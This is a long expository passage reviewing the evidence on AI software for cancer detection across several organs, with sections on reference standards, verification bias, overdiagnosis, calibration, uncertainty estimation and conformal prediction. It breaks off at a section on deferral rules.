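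Software that estimates the risk of malignancy could reduce follow-up of benign lung nodules. *External test of a deep learning algorithm* tested one such system on stored scans from 4,146 people in three European screening trials and compared it with the PanCan model, an established risk calculator. For nodules of 5 to 15 millimetres, when each method's threshold was set to catch every cancer diagnosed within a year, the software classed 68.1% of benign cases as low risk, compared with 47.4% for PanCan. Out of 1,000 people with a benign nodule, about 319 would still need follow-up with the software, compared with 526 with PanCan.

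This is a large improvement, but the researchers could find that threshold only because they already knew which nodules were cancer. In new patients, some cancers would probably fall below it. The software was also less accurate when the researchers matched cancers with benign nodules of similar size, with an AUC of 0.79, against 0.60 for PanCan. Much of the apparent accuracy of both methods therefore comes from larger nodules being more often malignant.

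Several groups have proposed letting software read screening scans first and clear the negative ones. *Histological proven AI performance in the UKLS CT lung cancer screening study* tested this on stored scans from 1,252 people in the United Kingdom and found that it would have reduced the reading workload by up to 79%. The software detected all 31 cancers but classed one as negative because it was smaller than the 100 mm³ limit. The study concludes that the approach does not lead to missed cancers, but the patient with that cancer would have received a negative result.

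Results may be worse outside screening, where scans often have thicker slices and patients have other lung diseases. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, a review, describes a test on 102 routine scans with 5-millimetre slices. Radiologists found 90% to 94% of the nodules and masses, while two commercial products found 80% to 89%. The products also made five to eight false marks per scan, while the radiologists made two to four.

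### Bowel: polyps in colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, software analyses live video from a camera in the bowel and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth on the bowel lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can develop into carcinoma over many years. Other kinds rarely do. The software therefore mostly detects growths that might become carcinoma, and the endoscopist can remove them during the procedure.

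Trials of AI in colonoscopy usually measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Randomised trials have generally found that the software raises this rate. There is good reason to hope that this will reduce bowel cancer, because patients of endoscopists with high detection rates are less likely to develop it later. But those endoscopists may also examine the bowel more slowly and find more of the large or flat polyps that matter most, so software that raises the rate mainly by pointing out tiny polyps may not bring the same benefit. The software also can't mark a polyp that the camera never shows, such as one behind a fold.

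Even if the software prevented some colorectal cancers, a trial would be unlikely to detect the benefit. Suppose that it raises the number of patients with a detected adenoma from 400 to 450 per 1,000, and that one in 100 of the extra adenomas would have become cancer within ten years. The software would then prevent one cancer per 2,000 colonoscopies. After ten years, a trial with 10,000 patients in each group would show a difference of about five cancers, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. These figures are invented, but any realistic ones lead to a similar problem.

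The drawbacks appear much sooner. Removing each extra polyp takes time and carries a small risk of bleeding, the polyp usually goes to a pathologist, and some patients will have their next colonoscopy earlier as a result. A higher polyp detection rate is a good result for the software but only indirect evidence about carcinoma.

### Prostate: MRI

In the prostate, software looks for carcinoma itself. Many prostate cancers grow so slowly that doctors prefer to monitor them, so studies count only "clinically significant" cancer. This usually means grade group 2 or higher on a scale from 1 to 5 that describes how abnormal the tissue looks under a microscope. Radiologists score the MRI scan on a separate 1-to-5 scale called PI-RADS, and a score of 3 or more often leads to a biopsy.

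The best recent test of software as an aid is *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2025), in which 61 readers from 17 countries judged stored scans from 360 men, 122 of whom had significant cancer. Each reader judged about 60 of the scans twice, once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart.

| | Readers alone | Readers with software |
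|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.882 | 0.916 |
| Sensitivity | 94.3% | 96.8% |
| Specificity | 46.7% | 50.1% |

The improvement was fairly small, and greater among less experienced readers. Even with the software, about half of the men without significant cancer had a positive result. The software alone had a higher AUC (0.947) than the readers using it. Three of the four centres that supplied the test scans had also supplied scans for developing the software, which may have improved its results.

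Another commercial system showed no clear benefit. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, six readers assessed scans from 100 patients with and without the system. Their AUC was 0.87 with it and 0.86 without, and their sensitivity was slightly lower with it. The study is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but it is a reason not to treat one good system as evidence for all of them.

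Radiologists in reading experiments also have less information than they normally would. The ASCO Post's *Prostate Cancer Detection With AI vs Radiologist Readings of MRI* covers the original study of the software that Twilt and colleagues used. The software beat the average radiologist in an experiment. But when the researchers compared it with the readings made during patients' care, specificity was almost identical at the same sensitivity (68.9% for the software and 69.0% for the radiologists), and they could not confirm that the software was non-inferior. One possible reason is that radiologists in a hospital have a fuller history and can talk to colleagues. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026) is the plan for a new study to test whether adding clinical information improves a later version of the software.

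Software might save more work by deciding the easier cases. Twilt and Saha (2026) simulated this with 400 stored scans in *Evaluating an AI-driven Triaging Workflow for MRI-based Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*. The software decided 195 of them. Overall sensitivity stayed about the same, at 89.0%, while specificity rose from 57.7% to 69.2%. Software has not been used this way in practice for prostate scans. However, DERM, a product for skin lesions, is already authorised to clear patients without a clinician's review, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*.

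A prospective trial called PARADIGM should give better evidence than studies of stored scans, in which doctors chose whom to biopsy without knowing what the software would have found. MedImaging's *International Study Assesses AI for Prostate Cancer MRI Interpretation* reports that the trial will enrol 500 men. A radiologist and the software will read each scan independently, and doctors will biopsy any lesion that either flags.

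### Pancreas: why a rare cancer produces so many false alarms

Pancreatic carcinoma often causes few symptoms until it has spread. Many people have a CT scan of the abdomen for some other reason, and software could check those scans for the carcinoma itself, which is the usual target, or for indirect signs such as a widened pancreatic duct. This is difficult because very few of these people have pancreatic carcinoma.

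The share of flags that are right (the positive predictive value) depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, which is the share of people who have the disease:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose that 100,000 people have a CT scan for another reason and that 50 of them have an undiagnosed pancreatic carcinoma. Software with a sensitivity of 90% would flag 45 of the 50.

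| Specificity | Cancers flagged | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 45 | 4,998 | 0.9% |
| 99% | 45 | 1,000 | 4.3% |
| 99.9% | 45 | 100 | 31% |

At a specificity of 99%, the software flags about 22 people without cancer for every one with it. Better sensitivity hardly helps, since only 4.8% of flags would be right even if the software found all 50 cancers at the same specificity. Reducing false alarms works much better, as does checking a group at higher risk, perhaps older people with newly diagnosed diabetes. If one person in 200 had the cancer, 31% of flags would be right at a specificity of 99%.

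Studies of the lung and the prostate show that the share of positive results that are correct depends partly on how common cancer is among the patients tested. In the Sheffield comparison of chest X-ray products, 1.4% of patients had a visible lung cancer, and between 1.5% and 28.4% of each product's tumour flags were correct. *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* tested software on 959 men at a hospital, 86.5% of whom had significant cancer. The software's specificity was only 37.2%, yet 90.3% of its positive results were correct.

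As with Transpara's test set, a high share of cancers would make pancreatic software look much better than it is in everyday use. At a specificity of 99%, about 99% of flags would be right if half of the scans showed cancer, compared with about 4% in everyday use. Each false alarm may lead to another scan, or to an ultrasound probe passed into the stomach and a needle biopsy. A trial with a realistic share of cancers would have to be very large, since even 100,000 scans would include only about 50 cancers from which to measure sensitivity.

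### Biopsy slides

Pathology software works on tissue or cells that doctors have already removed, so it can look for carcinoma directly. It may also grade a cancer or identify its type. Accuracy in one of these tasks is weak evidence of accuracy in the others.

Much current research uses foundation models, which are large networks trained on many images and then adapted to particular tasks. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (Hu, Tripodi and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on stored slides from American patients with breast or lung cancer. Every patient already had a cancer diagnosis, so the study does not measure detection. The models identified where a breast cancer biopsy came from in 85% to 89% of cases. They identified the molecular subtype of breast cancer, which affects treatment, in only 57% to 58%. A simple method using tumour gene activity reached 71%. The slides may not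 contain enough information to determine the subtype.

A thyroid study, *TAM-Chain* (Pham Ngoc, 2026), is closer to detection. Its software classified images of cells drawn from the thyroid with a needle as benign, suspicious or malignant. The software's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and has a maximum of 1, was 0.97 on 235 images from the original source and 0.70 on 1,015 images from elsewhere.

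The paper also reports that the software missed no cancers among the cases it classified in the original set, but it passed the other 45% to a pathologist. The test also left out the categories that pathologists use when they can't tell whether the cells are benign, where help would be most valuable.

### General-purpose models

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, also accept images, but the accuracy figures for purpose-built cancer detection products don't apply to them. A purpose-built product usually gives a score with a fixed operating point, so researchers can measure its sensitivity and specificity at that point. A general-purpose model normally answers in words, its answer can change with the wording of the question, and its developer may replace it within months.

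High marks on medical exam questions cannot replace this kind of measurement, because such questions tend to show a single selected picture with something to find, whereas most scans in a screening programme are normal. A more useful test would give the model complete scans from consecutive patients and compare its results with those of specialists and purpose-built products on the same cases, much as the Sheffield team did with chest X-rays.

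### Ranking the evidence

The evidence is strongest for breast screening, followed by lung. LungIMPACT and the Seoul trial both randomised people in ordinary care and recorded later cancer diagnoses, although neither showed a benefit for patients. Bowel ranks third because its randomised trials mostly measure polyps. Prostate software has some of the most encouraging accuracy figures, but because they come from stored scans, it ranks fourth until PARADIGM or a similar trial reports. Pathology ranks fifth because its tasks vary too much for a single accuracy figure to describe them, and the two studies above tested either cancers that doctors had already diagnosed or a simplified set of categories. Pancreas ranks last because good results on selected scans reveal little about how many false alarms the software would raise in everyday use.

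## Uncertainty about the right answer

Researchers measure accuracy by comparing the software's results with a reference standard, the evidence they accept as the truth about each patient. No reference standard is perfect, and the choice of standard can greatly change the measured accuracy.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography software on stored images from 115,973 women at five NHS screening services. The software's sensitivity was 91.3% when they counted only the cancers that screening had found at the time, but 54.1% when they also counted cancers found over the next 39 months.

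| When the cancer came to light | Cancers | Flagged by the software (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| At that screening | 876 | 800 (91%) |
| Before the next screening | 336 | 84 (25%) |
| At the next screening | 789 | 198 (25%) |
| Total | 2,001 | 1,082 (54%) |

The higher figure overstates the software's sensitivity because it leaves out every cancer that the readers missed. The lower figure may understate it, since some of the later cancers may not have existed at the time of the mammogram. The first human reader's sensitivity was only 43.7% by the standard that includes later cancers, so a low figure doesn't mean that the software is poor.

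### Biopsy, follow-up and expert panels

Biopsy is the strongest evidence, but the needle can miss the cancer, and two pathologists may interpret the same slide differently. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) studied 119 interval cancers in Switzerland. In 16 of these, the woman had been recalled for further tests after her screening mammogram, including some biopsies, and the tests had not found cancer. A study without later follow-up would have counted these recalls as false alarms. *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis*, a Dutch study, looked for such errors by checking whether women recalled at two successive screenings had the same lesion both times.

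For people with a negative result, the reference standard is usually follow-up, but no length of follow-up is ideal. Many slow-growing cancers are still undetected after one year, but by three years some of the cancers found will have developed since the original test. Kelly and colleagues also found that local databases could omit interval cancers, so they added known cases until each service's interval cancer rate matched its officially reported rate. They excluded women who had no later negative screening to confirm that they were free of cancer, which may have removed some women who find it hard to attend screening.

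Researchers use expert panels for questions that neither biopsy nor follow-up can answer, such as whether a cancer was already visible on an earlier image, but experts disagree. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, 14 radiologists described 26 cancers that either the software or a human reader had missed. Their agreement was below 0.40 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For eight women, the data recorded that cancer was present but not in which breast, so the radiologists voted on it, which left two of the eight cases unsettled. These were unusually hard cases, and agreement on ordinary ones would be better.

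A panel's answer also depends on what its members can see. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, studied mammograms with AI risk scores in the top 5% from women who had no cancer diagnosis in the next six years. Two reviewers rated 93% of the images as normal when they had the women's earlier mammograms for comparison, and 58% as normal in a second group of women whose earlier mammograms they did not have.

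### Verification bias

Verification bias arises when a test result influences who gets the reference test. In breast screening, clinics biopsy only the women they recall. A cancer that both the readers and the software miss therefore counts as a correct negative until it causes symptoms or shows up at the next screening, which makes sensitivity look too high.

The bias can also work against the software. When researchers test it on stored images, the readers have already decided which women had a biopsy. A cancer that only the software flagged therefore counts as a false alarm unless it appears during follow-up. In the British data, a study without follow-up would have misclassified about 282 of the software's flags as false alarms.

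Among the interval cancers that the software flagged, it marked the correct breast in 88% but the exact lesion in only 58%, so some of the flags may have been right by luck. A study that checks only whether a flagged woman later had cancer would count all of these flags as successes.

The obvious remedy is to give the reference test to some people whom neither the radiologist nor the software flagged, but this is expensive when cancer is rare. At the rate of interval cancers in MASAI, thorough testing of 10,000 cleared women might find only 16 of these cancers, along with some slower-growing ones. Taking a biopsy of whatever either the radiologist or the software flags, as in PARADIGM, is cheaper and gives a much fairer assessment of the software, but it can't reveal a cancer that both miss.

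### Interval cancers in hindsight

A reading error can plausibly explain an interval cancer only if the cancer was already visible on the screening mammogram. To identify such cases, Subelack and colleagues gave three radiologists the 119 Swiss mammograms mixed with 90 normal ones, without telling them where the cancers were. The radiologists agreed that 37 of the 119 should have led to further tests, and the researchers called these cancers potentially missed. The radiologists found nothing that warranted further tests in the other 82.

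Both groups include ambiguous cases. Of the 37 women with potentially missed cancers, 15 had further tests at the time, so the error may have happened at the clinic rather than during the reading. In the other 82 cases, the finding of "no abnormality" was often not unanimous at first. In 42 of them, at least one of the three radiologists initially gave the mammogram a suspicion score of 3 or more out of 5, before the panel decided against further tests.

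The software, iCAD's ProFound AI, gave a score of at least 50 out of 100 to 19 of the 37 potentially missed cancers and 11 of the 82 others. The 11 are doubtful evidence that it can detect some cancers that people can't see, although Subelack and colleagues interpret them that way. They make up 13.4% of the 82, and the paper gives the same percentage for a comparison population without breast cancer. The researchers also had no record of where the cancers were, so they could not check whether the software had marked the right place.

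The share of interval cancers that reviewers attribute to reader error ranges from 4% to 40%, depending on how they do the review, according to *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). Reviewers who know that a cancer is present and can see its position on later images are more likely to find signs of it on the screening mammogram.

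### Why estimates run from 5% to 78%

Many studies have estimated the share of interval cancers that software could have caught. UCLA Health's *AI may help identify breast cancers missed by mammograms*, which summarises a 2026 review, gives a range from about 5% to 78%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers count as a catch and which cancers they include in the total.

Two studies of Transpara have figures matching the ends of this range. In *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2024) report the 78%. The software had marked the right place in 93 of the 120 interval cancers with the highest score. There were 305 interval cancers altogether, so the software had given the highest score and marked the right place in about 30%. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography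 screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) report the low figure and also tried a very strict threshold.

| What counts as a catch | Lång and colleagues (Sweden) | Koch and colleagues (Norway) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score (10) | 143 of 429 (33%) | 122 of 305 (40%) |
| Highest score, right place marked, at least a faint sign in hindsight | 83 of 429 (19%) | 56 of 305 (18%) |
| As above, but excluding non-specific signs | not reported | 25 of 305 (8%) |
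| Right place marked, at least a faint sign, threshold flagging 1% of all women | 20 of 429 (5%) | not reported |

The two studies almost agree when the same definition is applied to both. Lower thresholds give much higher figures. Yu, Hoyt and colleagues (2025), in *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance*, found that Transpara flagged 90% of the cancers missed through reading errors, but they counted any score of 8 or more as a flag. Transpara's scores are designed to put about a tenth of screening mammograms in each category, so this threshold would flag roughly three in ten women screened.

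Even 18% or 19% is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because a radiologist has to believe the software's mark and the clinic then has to find the cancer. Most of the correct marks in the Norwegian study appeared in only one of the two views of the breast, which makes them easier to dismiss. In MASAI, the interval cancer rate was only 12% lower with the software, and that difference could be due to chance.

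### A high score on a normal-looking image

Sometimes the software gives a high score to an image in which the radiologist sees nothing wrong. The image may show a cancer that is still too subtle for people to recognise. The breast may instead have features that make a future cancer more likely, although none is present. Or the score may be a false alarm.

There is some evidence for each explanation. In *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* (2026), Martiniussen's group reviewed 61 women with breast cancer whose two previous mammograms had both received high scores from at least one of two AI products. Four years before diagnosis, each product had marked the site of the later cancer in about 60% of the women it had scored highly. Reviewers who knew where the cancer would appear still rated 89% of these correctly marked mammograms as normal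 or showing only non-specific signs. The women were selected from 281 because of their high scores, so the software would do much worse across all 281.

Gjesvik, Moshina and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection*, followed an unselected group of 116,495 Norwegian women through three screenings. Women who developed cancer already had higher average AI scores four to six years before diagnosis. But the top 1% of scores at the first screening included only 73 of the 1,607 women who later had cancer, and 849 who did not. About one in 13 of these women therefore developed cancer, and 95% of the later cancers were in women with lower scores.

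In women who stayed free of cancer for six years, about 70% of the software's false alarms were on specks of calcium, most of which the reviewers considered harmless.

Nobody yet knows what a clinic should do with such a score. A biopsy needs a target, and the mammogram may not provide a reliable one. MRI could look for a hidden cancer. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that adding MRI for women with extremely dense breasts cut interval cancers from about 5 to 2.5 per 1,000 screenings, with around 80 false positives per 1,000, or 32 for each interval cancer avoided. Selecting women by their software score might improve that ratio, and early trial results on detection are encouraging. However, RSNA, a North American radiology society, quotes the researcher Fiona Gilbert's estimate that offering extra imaging to the top 20% in the United Kingdom would require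 capacity for 440,000 women a year. It is also unclear how many of the extra cancers would have caused harm.

### Overdiagnosis

An overdiagnosed cancer is a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms in the person's lifetime. Because the diagnosis is correct, it counts as a success in accuracy studies. Doctors usually can't tell which patients they have overdiagnosed, because treatment removes the lesion before anyone can see what it would have done. Researchers can estimate how common overdiagnosis is only by comparing groups of people.

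Suppose software finds ductal carcinoma in situ in three women. The first woman's carcinoma would have become invasive before her next mammogram, so early surgery may spare her more serious treatment or save her life. The second woman's would never have spread, so she has surgery and perhaps radiotherapy that she didn't need. The third woman's would still have been in situ at her next screening, when the same operation would have worked equally well. All three count equally towards the detection rate, even though finding the carcinoma early helped the first woman, harmed the second and made little difference to the third.

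A lesion's grade partly indicates whether it would have caused symptoms. When Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader with software, the new arrangement found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed. Of these, 215 were invasive or high-grade in situ, which is reassuring. It also missed 40 cancers that the two readers had found, 35 of them also invasive or high-grade in situ. But grade is only a rough guide, since some small invasive cancers would never have caused symptoms.

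COMET, an American trial that published its two-year results in 2024, randomly assigned 957 women with low-risk ductal carcinoma in situ to standard treatment, which includes surgery, or to active monitoring. After two years, 5.9% of the women assigned to standard treatment and 4.2% of those assigned to monitoring had a diagnosis of invasive cancer in the same breast. Surgery reveals some invasive cancers, which may partly explain the higher figure in the standard-treatment group. Many women did not have their assigned treatment, and two years is short for a disease that can take a decade or more to progress. Still, the results suggest that finding low-risk disease early brings little immediate benefit.

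### When pathologists disagree

Biopsy can't settle every case, because some lesions lie on the border between benign and malignant. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) asked 115 American pathologists to judge 60 cases each, with one slide per case, and compared their answers with the consensus of three experts.

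| Experts' diagnosis | Same diagnosis | Less serious | More serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive carcinoma | 96% | 4% | – |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Atypia (abnormal cells, not cancer) | 48% | 35% | 17% |
| Benign without atypia | 87% | – | 13% |

The pathologists were very reliable on invasive carcinoma, but they disagreed with the experts on more than half of the atypia cases. The experts were unanimous on only 75% of cases before discussion. The test included far more borderline lesions than pathologists normally see, and they could not ask for a second opinion, so disagreement is less common overall in practice. For a borderline lesion, though, who read the slide may determine whether a study counts the software's flag as a cancer found or a false alarm.

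### Which doubts better software could remove

Better software could catch more of the cancers that are visible. In the Swiss study, ProFound AI gave scores below 50 to 18 of the 37 potentially missed cancers. Software could also raise fewer false alarms about harmless calcium, especially if it compared each mammogram with earlier ones.

Interval cancers may be harder for AI to detect. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, compared two versions of Transpara. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers given that score barely changed, at 44.5% compared with 45.0% for the older version. Other products may do better, but no software can find a tumour that had not begun to grow when the woman had her mammogram,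 and at best it can estimate her risk.

Researchers have to test or follow people with negative results to find the cancers that nobody flagged. They need trials like COMET, in which doctors leave some lesions in place and monitor them, to learn which in-situ carcinomas are harmless. Software trained on biopsy results is trained to recognise what pathologists call carcinoma, not to predict whether that carcinoma would have harmed the patient. It could help pathologists read borderline slides more consistently, but its developers would still have to decide whose diagnosis to treat as correct.

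## Uncertainty about one patient

Sensitivity and specificity describe groups, but a clinician has to decide about one person. Suppose software estimates from a woman's mammogram that she has a 3% probability of cancer, and the estimate is accurate. About 30 of every 1,000 women with the same estimate have cancer, but the estimate can't show whether she is one of them. Residual uncertainty is the doubt about her that remains after the software has given its result.

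The 3% also reflects only what the software analysed. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 women told the mammographer about a lump, and that 10 of the 30 cancers are among those 50. The risk is then 20% for a woman with a lump and about 2% for a woman without one, although all 1,000 women have the same score. A clinician can find out which group a woman is in by reading the mammographer's note, but software that analyses only the image can't.

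### Doubt from the image and doubt from the model

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the image. When dense tissue covers a small tumour, the mammogram may look just like one from a healthy woman with dense breasts. Training the model more would not help, because the image lacks the information, but an ultrasound might supply it. In thyroid samples, Pham Ngoc attributes this uncertainty to blurred images, uneven staining and overlapping cells.

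Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of the model's training data. If the training images included no women with scars from breast surgery, the network's output for such a scar is little better than a guess, even when the image is sharp. Training on more images of these scars would reduce the uncertainty.

The two kinds of doubt require different responses. A radiologist who has examined hundreds of scars can often settle a case that was new to the software. But if dense tissue hides a tumour, the radiologist sees the same uninformative image, so referring the case to her may help little without further tests.

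### Calibration

In a well-calibrated system, about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% probability of cancer have it. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) describes the two kinds of miscalibration. An overconfident system reports more certainty than its record supports, so people accept its errors with too little scrutiny. An underconfident system reports less certainty than its record supports, so people spend time checking cases it could have handled.

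The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort patients into bins by their stated probability, and compare the average stated probability in each bin with the share of patients in it who have cancer:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |observed_b − stated_b|

Here n_b is the number of patients in bin b, N is the total number, and the sum runs over all bins. The table shows an imaginary system tested on 10,000 women, 90 of whom have cancer.

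| Average stated probability | Women | Cancers | Observed share | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,000 | 18 | 0.2% | 4.8 |
| 40% | 900 | 27 | 3% | 37 |
| 90% | 100 | 45 | 45% | 45 |

The ECE is 0.90 × 4.8 + 0.09 × 37 + 0.01 × 45, or about 8.1 percentage points. The system still ranks women well, with an AUC of about 0.87 if each woman's score is the average for her bin. Half of the cancers are among the 100 women with the highest scores, but a clinician who told one of these women she had a 90% chance of cancer would be giving her twice the true figure.

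One common cause is the mix of images used in training. Because cancer is rare, developers often train the network on a much higher proportion of cancers than a clinic would see. Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, built each training batch from 20 mammogram images with cancer and 60 without, and for this reason they treat the outputs as scores rather than probabilities. Suppose a system's scores are accurate for this mix, in which a quarter of the images show cancer. In a screening group where 0.9% of women have cancer, a score of 50% corresponds to a true probability of about 2.7%, and a score of 90% to about 20%. A developer can correct this by subtracting about 3.6 from *z*, the value that the sigmoid turns into a score. This doesn't change the order of the patients, so the AUC stays the same.

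A low ECE is not enough either. Software that gave every woman a probability of 0.9% would have an ECE of zero in this group but would be useless. The ECE can also be low despite large errors where they matter most. In the table, the 45-point gap among the highest-scoring women adds less than half a point to the ECE because there are so few of them.

Calibration can improve with little change in accuracy. Tang and Chen trained two versions of a general medical model on the same images, one that wrote its answer as text and one that gave a probability for every possible answer. The two were similarly accurate, but the second had far smaller calibration errors on most tasks, by up to a factor of about ten. Tang and Chen note that the second version also received more detailed training signals, which may explain part of the difference.

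### Ensembles and randomised passes

A single score doesn't show whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. Researchers try to separate the two by obtaining several predictions for the same image and measuring how much those predictions differ.

An ensemble estimates uncertainty by comparing the predictions of several networks, often five, which developers train separately from different random starting weights. The networks should agree if the training set included enough similar images to determine the answer, but they may disagree if it included few, because each may have learned something different. This works fairly well, but five networks take about five times as much computation to train and run as one.

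Monte Carlo dropout, a method that needs less computation, runs one network many times on the same image. On each pass, the program randomly blanks out some of the network's internal signals, so the output varies. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) used 30 passes per image. A third method, test-time augmentation, changes the image instead of the network, for example by flipping or rotating it. These changes don't affect whether a tumour is present, so a large change in the output is a warning that the result may be unreliable.

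The split between the two kinds of doubt uses entropy, a measure of how undecided a probability is. For a probability *p* of cancer,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 when *p* is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 when *p* is 0.5. The entropy of the average prediction measures the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the separate predictions estimates the aleatoric part, and what is left over is epistemic:

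epistemic = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

Consider two mammograms, each with ten passes:

| Results of the ten passes | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Five at 0.05 and five at 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Both average 0.5. In the first case, every pass gives an ambiguous result, near 0.5. In the second, the passes give firm but conflicting answers, which suggests that training didn't establish how the model should classify the image.

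Maganti compared the methods on images of blood vessels in the retina. Flips and rotations identified the network's mistakes better than dropout did. They gave a wrongly classified pixel a higher uncertainty than a correct one 88% of the time, compared with 72% for dropout, and were about three times as fast. Finding vessels is a very different task from detecting carcinomas, so the ranking may not apply to carcinomas.

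Disagreement between the networks is also only an indirect sign of error, because five networks trained on the same images can all make the same mistake. If every example of a rare carcinoma in the training set was labelled "benign", all five may classify the next one as benign, and the estimated epistemic uncertainty will be close to zero.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and guarantees how often the set contains the right answer. It works with almost any existing system. Suppose a hospital accepts an error rate of 5% and has 1,000 calibration cases, which are patients with known diagnoses whose images the developers did not use in training.

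1. For each of the 1,000 patients, compute how badly the software did, as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct answer. If it gave a woman with cancer a 30% probability of cancer, her error score is 0.7.
2. Sort the 1,000 error scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 951st smallest as the threshold. The position comes from (1,000 + 1) × 0.95 = 950.95, rounded up.
4. For a new patient, work out the error score that each possible answer would have if it were correct, and keep every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

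Suppose the threshold is 0.7. If the software gives a new patient a 20% probability of cancer, "cancer" has an error score of 0.8 and "normal" has a score of 0.2, so the set contains only "normal". At a 40% probability, the scores are 0.6 and 0.4, so the set contains both answers and the result is inconclusive.

The guarantee assumes that the new patient comes from the same population as the 1,000. Her error score is then equally likely to fall in any of the 1,001 possible positions among theirs, so the chance that it is no higher than the 951st smallest of their scores is at least 951/1,001, or just over 95%. This holds even if the software is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although more of the sets will then contain both answers. The guarantee no longer holds if new patients differ from the calibration cases, as they may at another hospital.

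Hu and colleagues applied the method to their models of breast and lung cancer, aiming for sets that contained the right answer 90% of the time. The sets contained it 90% to 93% of the time. When a model's first choice was wrong, the set still contained the right answer in 73% to 87% of cases, partly because the sets were large. For the site of a lung biopsy, only 1.4% of the sets contained a single answer.

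The 95% is also an average over all the calibration groups a hospital might have drawn. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that an unlucky group can give poor coverage (the share of sets that contain the right answer). With 1,000 calibration cases, true coverage will usually be between about 93.6% and 96.3%. With only 100, it could easily be as low as 91%.

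### When cancer is rare

A more serious problem is that the guarantee covers all patients together. Suppose 80 of 10,000 women screened have cancer (0.8%). Software that always returns "normal" is right for the other 9,920, or 99.2%, so it meets a 95% target even though it misses every cancer.

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) explains that overall coverage is the average of the coverage in each class, weighted by how common the class is. Here that is 0.992 × 100% + 0.008 × 0% = 99.2%, so coverage among the women with cancer hardly affects the result.

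This happens in real data too. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) tested the method on photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion. It met its overall target, but coverage was too high for ordinary moles and too low for every other kind, including melanoma. Outside medicine, *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) reports that, for software that predicts the properties of molecules, coverage of the rare class fell from a 90% target to 38.9% in one analysis and to 4.2% on a very unbalanced dataset.

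The remedy is to check coverage separately for cancers and set their own threshold. *Radiomics-Based Thyroid Nodule Classification with Label-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (2026) does this for ultrasound images of thyroid nodules. The result for each nodule is benign, malignant, both or neither.

Separate thresholds require many more calibration cases. If 0.8% of women have cancer, 1,000 calibration cases include only about eight cancers. With a 5% error rate, the threshold for cancer would be the ninth smallest of eight error scores, which doesn't exist, so every set would have to include "cancer". A hospital would need cases from about 2,400 women to get the minimum of 19 cancers, and from 125,000 women to get 1,000.

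Even then, the guarantee applies to how often women with cancer receive a set that includes "cancer", but a clinician usually wants to know how often a woman whose set contains only "cancer" really has it. With 95% coverage in each class, up to 5% of the 9,920 healthy women, or 496, could receive "cancer" as their only answer. Even if all 80 women with cancer also received it, only about one in seven of these results would be right.

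When only two answers are possible, a system can meet its coverage target and still be wrong every time it gives a single answer. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a system could reach 90% coverage by giving 80% of patients a single correct answer, 10% a single wrong answer and 10% both answers. It could also do so by giving 90% of patients both answers and the other 10% a single wrong one. They therefore advise against using conformal prediction to choose which cases software should decide.

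### Deferral and the risk–coverage curve

A deferral rule determines when software passes a case to a clinician instead of deciding it. The simplest rule defers every case whose uncertainty is above a threshold.

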